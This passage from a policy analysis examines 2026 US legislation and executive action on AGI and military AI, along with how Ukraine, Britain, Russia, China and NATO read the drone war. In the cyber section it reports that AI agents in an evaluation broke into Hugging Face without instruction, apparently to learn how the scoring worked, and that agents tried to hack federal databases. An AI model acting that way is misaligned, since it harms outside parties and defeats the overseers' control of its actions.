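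Congress put most of the bill into the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The AGORA database reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
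| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |
| Duties that mention AGI | 5 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus an assessment of whether people can override the AI |
| Resources | Includes purchase commitments and loans | Estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure needed |
| Minimum number of meetings | None | One every three months |
| Deadline to set up the committee | April 1, 2026 | April 1, 2026 |
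| Deadline to report to Congress | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |

Section 1535 names 13 officials as members, with the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The others are the second-ranking officers of the five services and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add more. The list does not include the under secretary for policy, whose office is responsible for the directive on autonomous weapons.

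The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. It must also forecast how various technologies, including frontier models and computer chips that imitate the brain, could lead to AGI. It has to work out whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against one that uses it. The remaining duties, which don't mention AGI by name, cover the effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI on commanders and a strategy for adopting it with human control.

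The missing definition could change what the committee reports. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a description from IBM, under which AGI matches or exceeds people at *any* task, while Rounds had required only *most* tasks. The committee could use the same forecasts to report that AGI is far away by IBM's standard or close by Rounds's.

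A broader subject explains the committee's new name at least as well as skepticism about AGI does, because a committee on AI "futures" can also look at systems that are dangerous or useful without being AGI. OpenAI released the disappointing GPT-5 a week after Rounds introduced his bill, so lawmakers had time to lose interest in AGI, but they kept it in four of the committee's duties and added quarterly meetings and the assessment of human override.

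The new name makes the committee harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as a body to shape the Pentagon's "advanced AI strategy" and never uses the term AGI.

### No sign of the committee

Hegseth had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The Congressional Research Service published its summary six days later and did not say whether he had. By early December, there was no public report that the committee existed or had met. If he had set it up on time, the committee should have held at least two meetings by then.

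He may have followed the law without any public sign of it. Senior officials can meet without announcing it, and the law requires the Pentagon to publish only the unclassified part of the final report. But the Pentagon publicizes much of its work on AI, including GenAI.mil and a new logo for its AI office, and it would probably have mentioned a committee it considered important in a press release or a speech.

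If the Pentagon missed the deadline, Ukraine would be a poor explanation without further evidence. The department was fighting Iran that spring and was in a dispute with Anthropic, and either could have delayed a committee whose members already had demanding jobs.

The push for this work seems to have come from Congress. In the House, Representative John Moolenaar's 2025 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* also proposed a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI, to use the technology's "transformative potential", assess its implications for national security and analyze China's pursuit of it. The Pentagon showed some interest in later models through its own contracts with the frontier laboratories, announced in the same month as Rounds's bill, but there is no sign that it asked for a committee on AGI.

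### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an amendment that would permanently establish in law an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" run by the Pentagon's AI office (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Section 1535, by contrast, expires at the end of 2027.

Harrigan also defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of domains. His examples were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offense, autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Most of these could make a model dangerous, but few are closely related to steering a drone. The amendment would also require the office to define tiers of AGI. This avoids some of the problems with a single threshold, because the Pentagon could prepare for a model with expert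 cyber abilities without first deciding whether it was AGI.

The initiative would have several practical jobs:

- It would run wargames on crises that AGI might cause, then write plans for responding to them with AI developers and the owners of large data centers.
- It would look for ways to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, possibly borrowing from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets.
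- A dedicated cell would track progress toward AGI in China and other rival countries.
- The office would assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself, in a centralized and highly secure project.
- Every general and admiral would study AI, including the problem of controlling it.

Harrigan evidently worried that the Pentagon lacked the staff for this. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and some would spend 90 days or more working at leading laboratories. The AI office would have a year to produce a plan for including its findings in war plans.

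The House adopted a Harrigan amendment in July, but it is unclear how much of this survived. The amendment list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes his No. 153 as making the AI office prioritize tracking China's AI and prepare to counter adversarial AI, but doesn't mention AGI. The summary may have left AGI out, or Harrigan may have narrowed the amendment after June.

The vote shows little about what House members believed. They adopted No. 153 by voice vote in a block of 54 amendments, which also covered prohibited dietary supplements and LED lights on Navy ships. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate for the whole block, or about 44 seconds per amendment. Nobody forced a separate vote, which is some evidence that preparing for advanced AI was uncontroversial, but few members probably studied the details.

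The same block included an amendment from Representative Don Davis on low-cost autonomy modules for small drones. He wanted the Pentagon to look beyond AI autopilots to targeting software. The House approved the block in a single voice vote, so it backed both narrow autonomy of the kind used in Ukraine and preparation for more advanced AI from rivals without having to choose between them.

Before becoming law, Harrigan's amendment would have to survive negotiations between the House and Senate, as Rounds's idea had the year before. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed the whole bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the amount of money in the bill. When Cooper and Burke (2026)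 compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate still had only a committee version.

### The cyber tests and the Hugging Face breach

Rounds and Harrigan's legislation dealt with systems that might arrive later. In 2026, frontier laboratories also produced results that mattered immediately, mostly in cyber operations.

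In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

The number of steps makes the result more worrying than 30 percent sounds. Suppose that all the steps are equally hard and that success on one doesn't affect the next. To finish 30 percent of the time, a model must then complete each step about 96 percent of the time:

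0.963³² ≈ 0.30

A slightly weaker model that succeeded on 90 percent of steps would finish only 3 percent of the time and might look harmless, while one that succeeded on 99 percent would finish 72 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attacks have easy and hard steps. But a small improvement in a model can turn occasional success into regular success, so officials have a reason to prepare before the success rate is high.

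In September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework and one that none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI has mixed incentives in rating its own model, because a high rating brings restrictions that can drive customers away but also advertises how capable the model is. The rating therefore deserves less weight than a government test, although a company's warning about its own product is hard to dismiss.

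The third piece of evidence was an accident in July, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates frontier models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Its main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack that company, so the breach, unlike a benchmark score, is evidence about control as well as ability. A drone that hits the wrong truck has failed at its task, whereas these agents were good at breaking into a network but did it in the wrong place.

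### Do cyber tests persuade because they resemble operations?

A test that resembles a military operation should persuade a defense official more than an exam would, because a high score in mathematics doesn't show what a model could do in a war. A simulated network attack can be such a test, since militaries already break into networks and the simulation can run the same software as a real network. Ukraine's official test of drone guidance was less like combat because it was apparently run without jamming.

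A simulated attack can still overstate a model's ability, because real defenders may notice an intruder, cut off its access and change their passwords. A model can fail seven test runs and complete three, but in a real operation the first failure might end the campaign. The Hugging Face breach is more convincing on this point because the target was real.

Rounds's bill and Section 1535 came before all three test results, so the results could not have influenced them. Harrigan filed his amendment two months after the Mythos test and included advanced cyber capabilities in his list. The Mythos result may have helped his case, but it may not have been the reason for the amendment, since Moolenaar had proposed a similar, less detailed initiative the year before.

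The White House acted after the breach and after the Astra rating. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that a new task force followed episodes in which AI agents had gone rogue and tried to hack into federal databases, but it doesn't mention test scores. This suggests that the White House was responding to the incidents, and perhaps to the public alarm they caused, more than to any resemblance between tests and operations. It also faced growing calls for guardrails and public frustration with data centers shortly before the midterm elections, according to CNN.

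The Pentagon also wanted to work with Mythos, even during its dispute with Anthropic. A test showing that a model can break into networks may therefore persuade officials both to fear a rival that has such a model and to want one themselves.

### The order, the accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) quotes the order's description of improving AI capabilities as "a new era of Super Intelligence". The same day, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

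Of the two documents, the accord is the more serious response to danger. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits" to make sure their models behave as intended. These include internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by each company's board. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists cyberattacks among the main risks the accord is meant to address.

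Signing the accord was voluntary, and it appears to have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". He ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders had recently asked for it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management share the leadership. The announcement set no timeline and gave no indication of the group's authority. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed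 Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the new role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

The group's early work was more cautious than its name suggests. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day window for its work, and decided to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which was no longer a hypothetical problem after the Hugging Face breach.

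This closely resembles part of the work Congress had assigned to the Pentagon committee. The 120 days end around February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the committee's report is due. Michael belongs to both groups, since the under secretary for research and engineering is one of the 13 officials named in Section 1535. He also supervises the Pentagon's AI office. If the committee doesn't exist, officials might point to the task force as a substitute, but the task force's report on risks to the whole country need not cover how a commander would override a model or how the Pentagon should defend against an adversary with AGI.

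Clayton seems to see AI as both useful and dangerous. At his confirmation hearing, he called it a "game changer" and said that something that is both an opportunity and a threat needs attention. CNN reports that Trump ranks outpacing China and preserving economic gains above public concerns about AI, and that he had previously called fears about it a "hoax".

### A new name for the AI office

The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted". UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, citing Breaking Defense, adds that the office's mission did not change. The office still runs GenAI.mil and supports the Maven Smart System,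 an intelligence and targeting platform.

The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The term therefore includes a chatbot that drafts emails and a drone's target tracker. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence overall, so an outsider could reasonably assume that an office with this name works on such systems.

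Trump gave a simpler reason for the change, saying that the word "artificial" makes people think the technology isn't real. This objection to the old name doesn't depend on any forecast that machines will surpass people. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the new term "more aspirational than accurate".

Officials also have little choice about using the new term. On October 8, Trump posted that anyone who used the old term would be "THE ENEMY!" Later that month, the Navy ordered its personnel to use the new one in correspondence, wargame documents, websites and reports to Congress. Senior commanders had 30 days to check their public releases and presentations and then had to report that they had finished.

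The order can make concern about AGI harder to find. Suppose an officer's 2025 report used "AI" a hundred times and "superintelligence" twice, both times to warn about systems that might escape human control. Under the new rules, the same report would contain "super intelligence" 102 times, and a search for the term would not separate the two warnings from the other uses. Statutes still use the old terms, and the Navy will keep citing them as written until Congress amends them. Section 1535, for example, still refers to artificial general intelligence.

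The office's ambitious new name is some evidence that the administration is enthusiastic about AI as a weapon and a tool. Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure decisive military superiority. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* says the office's mission is to enable an "SI-First" military, which is a new name for January's "AI-first" policy.

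### Pentagon officials and the pace of AI

Even after the July breach, Stanley and the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, both rejected a slowdown in AI. Their position fits the Pentagon policy that Hegseth set in January, before any of the year's cyber results.

Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas, according to the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department). "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said. He gave Stanley's team 30 days to define measures of how fast the department was deploying AI and required reports at least monthly after that. He also said barriers in data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation" would now count as operational risks.

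There is a reasonable argument for this, since a useful program can be stuck for years waiting for approval, and soldiers without a tool that works are at risk too. Steckler's study of barriers to military adoption gives many examples of such delays. But officials judged on deployment get credit for putting a model into service and none for finding out that it's unreliable. The department had also cut its testing office and left most of its responsible-AI jobs empty, so few of the people best placed to argue for waiting remained.

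Hegseth created a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive requirements unless they are in a statute. The team could waive an internal rule about testing a model, but not the AGI requirements in Section 1535.

Officials can refuse to slow down AI for different reasons, so a refusal at a press conference reveals little about what they think of AGI. Stanley might believe AGI is decades away and see no reason to give up useful software now. He might believe it is two years away and will decide who wins the next war, which would give him even less reason to let China catch up. Or he might think it is near and dangerous, but expect a pause to fail because China would ignore it.

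One would expect almost any defense official competing with China to promise to go faster. Support for a slowdown would be more informative, because an official would be unlikely to accept the disadvantage without thinking the danger was serious. Restrictions on particular models would also be informative, though less so. If the Pentagon delayed a system it badly wanted because the model might act outside its orders, that would be good evidence of concern about control.

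### AGI as an advantage and as a danger

Many American statements about AGI mix hope of using it with fear of what it might do. However, an official who wants AGI before China gets it may not worry at all about losing control of it. Hegseth's testimony to senators was hopeful, although it concerned AI in general. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, he says "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and lists faster targeting among the benefits.

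A rival's AGI and an uncontrollable AGI are different dangers and call for different responses. Spying, export controls and better defenses might help against a rival, but they would do little about American agents that attack the wrong network. The main proposals address both dangers, to different degrees.

| | Using it | A rival using it | Losing control of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds's bill | A strategy and new ways to pay for adoption | Strategies to counter an adversary's AGI | Ethical and policy guardrails |
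| Section 1535 | A strategy for adoption | Defenses against an adversary's AGI | Human override, limits on misuse |
| Harrigan's June text | A possible Pentagon project to build AGI | A cell to track China, protection against theft | Crisis wargames, training in AI control |
| Super Intelligence Force | Keeping the United States ahead | Risks to infrastructure and biosecurity | A report on model control |

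Most of the detail in the congressional texts concerns rivals and military uses, but concern about control grew between July 2025 and June 2026. Rounds asked for guardrails in a short clause. Congress then added the assessment of human override to Section 1535, and Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to study models that deceive people or act autonomously. The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would also create a program to report, track and fix incidents involving the Pentagon's own AI. That program isn't about AGI, but it could record early signs of a model that doesn't follow instructions.

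Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, expresses the fear of losing control much more strongly. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, he warns that AI will either "submit to law or become law unto itself". He describes the contest with China as only one of two AI races. If he is right, the country's lead over China doesn't measure its safety, because the American system might be the one that gets out of control.

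Fear of a rival can also increase the danger of losing control of AGI. Harrigan's proposal for a secure Pentagon project to develop AGI makes sense if the main risk is that China steals the technology or builds it first. But the project might create the system he wants officers to prepare for if the main risk is that nobody knows how to control it. He asked only for an assessment, which would have to cover emergency plans. The officials who wrote it would need to decide which danger was greater, and they couldn't determine that from drone hit rates or success at breaking into networks.

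Congress set aside no money for AGI work in Section 1535, and Harrigan's June text included no amount either. The Senate Armed Services Committee did back creating a military command for autonomous systems. In the same bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, it asked for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The committee approved the bill on June 12, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

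## How Ukraine, Russia, China, Britain and NATO read the same war

American officials watch the war in Ukraine from far away, and most frontier AI laboratories are in the United States. If combat evidence displaces concern about AGI, the effect should be strongest in Ukraine and Russia, which are doing the fighting, weaker in Britain and the rest of NATO, which are arming one side, and weakest in China.

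Officials' public statements don't follow that order. Ukraine's president has treated the war as a reason to worry more about where AI is heading, and Britain is training AI on Ukrainian combat data while planning international standards for AI. Russia's and China's views are much harder to determine, because outsiders infer most of them from weapons, exercises and newspaper essays.

### Fedorov, Tsvok and a single operating system

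Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister from January to July 2026, tried to put AI at the center of the country's defense. He said the future of war belonged to autonomous systems, according to StartupCafe's *Ucraina va oferi date reale de război startup-urilor de apărare*. His immediate aim was to have drones and other systems that would find targets faster, analyze the situation and help people make decisions. His long-term hope, cited in Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026), an article published by the US Army War College, is that robots will do all the fighting and nobody will be left in the kill zone.

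Some of Ukraine's commanders disagreed with Defense Minister Fedorov about how to fight. KANW's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026) reports that Fedorov accused the head of the armed forces, Oleksandr Syrsky, of blocking modernization. President Zelensky said the two men could work together only with him as mediator, and he dismissed Fedorov. By November both men had been replaced.

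The new minister, Yevhen Khmara, and the new commander-in-chief discussed weapons priorities for 2027 that month. They wanted more Ukrainian production, modernized weapons and longer-range strikes, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Has Set Priorities for the Armed Forces' Armaments for 2027*, whose summary doesn't mention AI. But the news agency Ukrinform reported that Khmara signed a letter of intent with Denmark on AI for defense in November. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the ministry had lost interest in AI, and the absence of AGI from such a list is even weaker evidence of a lack of interest in AGI.

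The ministry's AI center, A1, opened in March 2026 with British support. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, said in the Associated Press's *The AP Interview* (2026) that AI was a matter of survival for Ukraine and that the aim was to be efficient on the battlefield, not to reach "100% autonomy."

Tsvok's plans go well beyond drone guidance. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Hunder (2026) reports that he wants one operating system to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. In an interview with BBC News Ukraine, he said Ukraine already had a "digital twin" of the battlefield, a huge body of data describing it, and now had to learn to interpret the data quickly. He also expected drone swarms to appear in 2026.

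This complicates the idea that combat leads officials to favor narrow autonomy. Ukraine buys guidance modules in large numbers, but its AI center also wants software that advises a force of about a million people. That job is closer to what frontier models do in command posts than to what a tracker does when it follows a truck. It still isn't AGI, since a program could be very good at planning a defense and useless at everything else.

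Such a system would also test Ukraine's rules on human control. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the rules may leave much uncovered, perhaps including Hornet drones that search for trucks. Tsvok told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace the people supervising them.

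### A small case of the war moving staff

Tsvok's career is close to direct evidence that the war displaced other AI work. He used to run the government's civilian AI center, where he led the launch of a national language model project and an AI strategy to 2030. When he took the defense job in March, he wrote that he had decided to focus on military AI because of the war, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. The civilian center's technical director moved with him.

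But the work they left was a civilian language project, not AGI research. Roman Kyslyi, Tsvok's successor, told 24 Kanal that the project was part of Ukraine's "AI sovereignty". More good Ukrainian text in training data helps models understand the language and reduces the share of Russian propaganda they absorb. The government replaced Tsvok, so the work continued without him.

A year before A1 opened, Mamediieva (2025) found in *Military AI* that Ukraine's military AI efforts were largely reactive, serving immediate battlefield needs without a long-term strategy. This is the most plausible way for a war to draw attention away from AGI, since officials who need a jam-resistant drone this month have little time for a system that may not exist for ten years. Tsvok's forecasts now extend three to five years, so the ministry does some longer-term thinking, but it concerns this war rather than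 AGI.

### Zelensky's warnings at the United Nations

Zelensky has talked about AI differently from his defense ministry. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because it now included AI, according to Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race* (2025).

A year later he went further, saying there was a real possibility that AI, and not only people, would start making decisions on the battlefield in 2027, and that the world needed peace before then. According to Vanguardia's *La guerra en Ucrania debe terminar*, he also told the assembly that some of AI's biggest proponents say it is still mostly digital but will one day manipulate atoms, and that the world had better be at peace when it does.

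That prediction is about AI much more capable than guidance modules. Ukraine's president, whose army uses AI every day, took it seriously enough to repeat it at the UN, and he combined it with the combat evidence in a single argument for peace. The displacement theory predicts the opposite for the country closest to the front.

His speech is still weak evidence about AGI in particular, because he didn't use the term and had other reasons to make the argument. Ukraine wants pressure on Russia to end the war, and a deadline tied to AI adds to it. Reports also differ on what he wanted to slow down. Vanguardia reported that he joined calls to slow the development of AI, while the Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported a narrower request, for slower development of technology and weapons designed to strike people.

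Ukraine's president warned about battlefield AI while his own government was developing it. The two positions are compatible, since a country under attack can want both sides to stop developing it and still refuse to stop alone. But an outsider who looked only at what Ukraine funds and organizes would miss the president's concern.

### What Ukraine's combat data is good for

Ukraine's allies learn about AI in the war partly from data Ukraine shares with them. In January 2026 Fedorov promised a system on which allies could train their software, and he has called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. Germany made a deal in April for access to data from DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. In August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs,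 the defense ministry's platform for training AI models.

*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies may train models there but, like Ukrainian developers, can't take the data out. In late November the ministry announced that it would connect Avengers Labs to a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom. According to the Ukrainian outlet OBOZ.UA, more than 130 companies had used that platform to build over 1,000 models for intercepting aircraft and drones. These numbers show strong interest but don't measure how many of the models work.

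The five million frames are pictures in which people have marked the objects. At 30 frames a second, they would fill only about 46 hours of video:

5,000,000 / 30 / 3,600 ≈ 46

The labeled frames are less than 0.005 percent of Ukraine's millions of hours of drone footage. They probably come from many different flights, which makes them more varied and more useful than 46 hours of continuous video. Much of their value presumably comes from the labeling, because it takes a lot of work and a foreign company would struggle to find people who can recognize a camouflaged howitzer from above.

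The ministry says systems trained on the data analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). "Help identify" could mean finding a hidden tank or confirming one that an analyst had already noticed. The figure also leaves out false alarms, and a system that flagged nearly every object would identify a high share of real targets too.

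Pictures of tanks, artillery and drones are excellent for training recognition software but are little help in judging whether AGI is near. An ally's agreement with Ukraine will therefore concentrate on narrow autonomy and command software, however much the ally worries about AGI. Ukraine also gains if its allies come to see combat data as the key to military AI, because that strengthens its bargaining position.

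Fedorov also has a private interest. In a December interview in The Straits Times, *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026), he urged Europe to invest more in AI-powered weapons. At the time, he was setting up a company, Mission Defence, to build an "army of robots", with Alex Karp of Palantir among its investors. He didn't mention AGI, but he had little reason to, since his business was robots.

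### Britain's two approaches to AI

Britain's main document on military AI with Ukraine is the *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on August 24, 2026. The two countries intend to develop models together, share data and computing power, and cooperate on autonomous systems and on checking that AI works safely. They plan to start with pilot projects. The declaration is not legally binding and doesn't mention AGI or frontier models.

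Antoniuk reports that Britain is expected to use the technology first at a defense site at home, to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence." Britain and Ukraine will also work on low-power AI chips for drones and other weapons, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, UK sign landmark new military AI partnership*. A defense source told Janes that Britain was considering using data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

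Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web", a command system to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Ruzic reports that Luke Pollard, a British defense minister, has called Ukraine "a laboratory for war" and wants to cut procurement times from six years to two.

Britain divides its AI work between ministries, so the focus on drones in these military plans doesn't mean the government is ignoring frontier models. The British institute that tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack belongs to the science ministry. In September, a month after signing the deal with Ukraine, Burnham said Britain would begin work on global AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). He also announced a defense partnership with Washington to detect cyberattacks on critical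 infrastructure.

### Three models of military AI adoption

Ruzic offers a framework for comparing how these militaries buy and develop AI. He describes three approaches, and treats Ukraine separately because its methods depend on the country fighting for its survival.

| Approach | What it gives priority to | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Western, "compliance-optimized" | Oversight, reliability, sophisticated technology | Speed, low cost, quick changes |
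| Russian, "battlefield-validated" | Fast fielding and constant changes based on combat | Reliability, ethical review, secure supplies |
| Chinese, "systematically extractive" | Western technology combined with Russian speed | Democratic accountability |
| Ukraine's wartime system | Speed, through donors, small firms and engineers who work close to the troops | Methods that would survive in peacetime |

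Ruzic concludes that the West will keep its lead in algorithms but could still lose a war because its rivals adapt faster. He draws on the war much more directly than Horowitz and Kahn do in their essay on AGI. He uses evidence from combat to argue that superior algorithms matter less than people think, so an official who accepted his argument might well pay less attention to frontier laboratories.

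He doesn't mention AGI, however, and he treats good algorithms and fast adaptation as separate advantages, which is a gap in his argument that matters for AGI. Frontier models already write a lot of code, and drones adapt largely through software updates. If better models let engineers update drones sooner, the country with the best laboratories might also adapt fastest.

His evidence for the Western model is mixed. Programs often take the five to ten years he describes, but he presents Replicator as proof that the Pentagon can field weapons in 18 to 24 months, although the program fell far short of its target. The LUCAS drone would have been a better example. Britain's declaration combines promises of speed with safeguards and joint checks, so it only partly fits his first model, although issuing a declaration is easier than producing a weapon.

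Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge weapons mainly by cost per effect, meaning the cost of each target destroyed. He compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 attack drone that destroys one. The attack drone looks ten times better, but only if it never misses. At a hit rate of 40 percent, each hit would cost $75,000 and it would look only four times better. His example also ignores the Reaper's missiles, the value of the targets, and the scout that often has to find a target for the cheap drone. The measure is useful, but it doesn't capture the value of a command system whose effect is a better decision, so it would favor drones over such software even if the software were worth more.

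### Russia and China from the outside

Ruzic's main evidence for Russia is the Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed that 77.7 percent hit. If that figure depends on videos Russia chose to publish, it probably leaves out many misses.

He also writes that Russian algorithms select targets without meaningful human review. That may be true of the V2U, but his most recent Lancet example doesn't support it. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a German-made anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region after reconnaissance drones sent its coordinates. The strike shows that reconnaissance and attack drones work well together, but humans alone may have chosen the target.

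Russia seems to want more autonomy. It set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2025. Rob Lee, an American analyst, expects it to make more Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to try to put AI in them, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He adds that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. A Ukrainian air defense commander told Reuters that Russia was using AI to plan attacks on cities, so its interest may extend to command software.

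None of this reveals what Russian leaders think about AGI. President Putin's best-known remark on AI, that whoever leads in it will rule the world, dates from 2017, more than four years before the invasion. It shows that he already took the subject seriously, but not what he has learned from the war.

For China, Ruzic relies on Wang Ronghui, who wrote two essays on "dissipative warfare" in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, in 2023 and 2025. Chinese writers call a war "intelligentized" when AI is involved at every stage. Wang's version, dissipative warfare, aims to create disorder in an enemy's military, politics and economy faster than the enemy can restore order. AI would speed up a continuous cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and evaluating. Ruzic thinks the Chinese see Western human review as a delay they can exploit.

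Wang's idea is far broader than narrow autonomy, but it is not about AGI. Two essays, even in an official newspaper, are weaker evidence than the "doctrine" Ruzic calls them. Ruzic admits that China's institutions are opaque and that he deduced his third model from outside indicators. One of them is a 2024 exercise in which China practiced blockading Taiwan with ships, aircraft and rocket forces. The exercise is good evidence of planning for Taiwan, but it shows little about AI or what China learned from Ukraine.

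China's military suppliers have shown interest in general models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used AI from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. CSET found that the Chinese state also backs research toward AGI. If the Chinese military rarely writes about AGI, the reason may be that civilian institutions are doing AGI research, as in Britain, or that the military is keeping its own work secret.

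### NATO's lessons center and its purchase of Maven

NATO opened its Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025 specifically to learn from the war. Ukrainian and NATO staff work there together. They study what has happened in combat, where AGI has not been used, so they are unlikely to raise concerns about it.

NATO's 2025 purchase of Palantir's Maven targeting system is evidence of what the alliance wanted from AI. NATO said its version would use large language models along with other kinds of AI. The alliance was studying a war full of small target-tracking programs on drones, but it bought command software that includes general models. An official could support that purchase and still think AGI is a century away.

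NATO members would also have to settle large disagreements before taking a common position on AGI. UNN reported that shortly before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries asked for mandatory safeguards on advanced AI. The United States did not support them. French President Emmanuel Macron took a third position, wanting a shared open model that would keep countries from depending on the major powers. Officials writing an alliance document might leave AGI out simply because their governments couldn't agree on what to say.

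### Which silences can be explained

A military might say nothing about AGI because it is busy with the war, because its country has no frontier AI laboratory, or because it keeps such work secret. Its silence can help identify the reason only if some of these explanations don't apply.

| | Fighting in this war? | Leading laboratory at home? | Secretive about military AI? | Can it separate the explanations? |
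|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | No | Partly | Only a little |
| Russia | Yes | No | Very | No |
| China | No | Yes, or close to it | Very | Only a little |
| Britain | No, but it uses the combat data | Yes, Google DeepMind is in London | Less | Best of the five |
| NATO | No, but members arm Ukraine | Only in some member countries | Partly | No |

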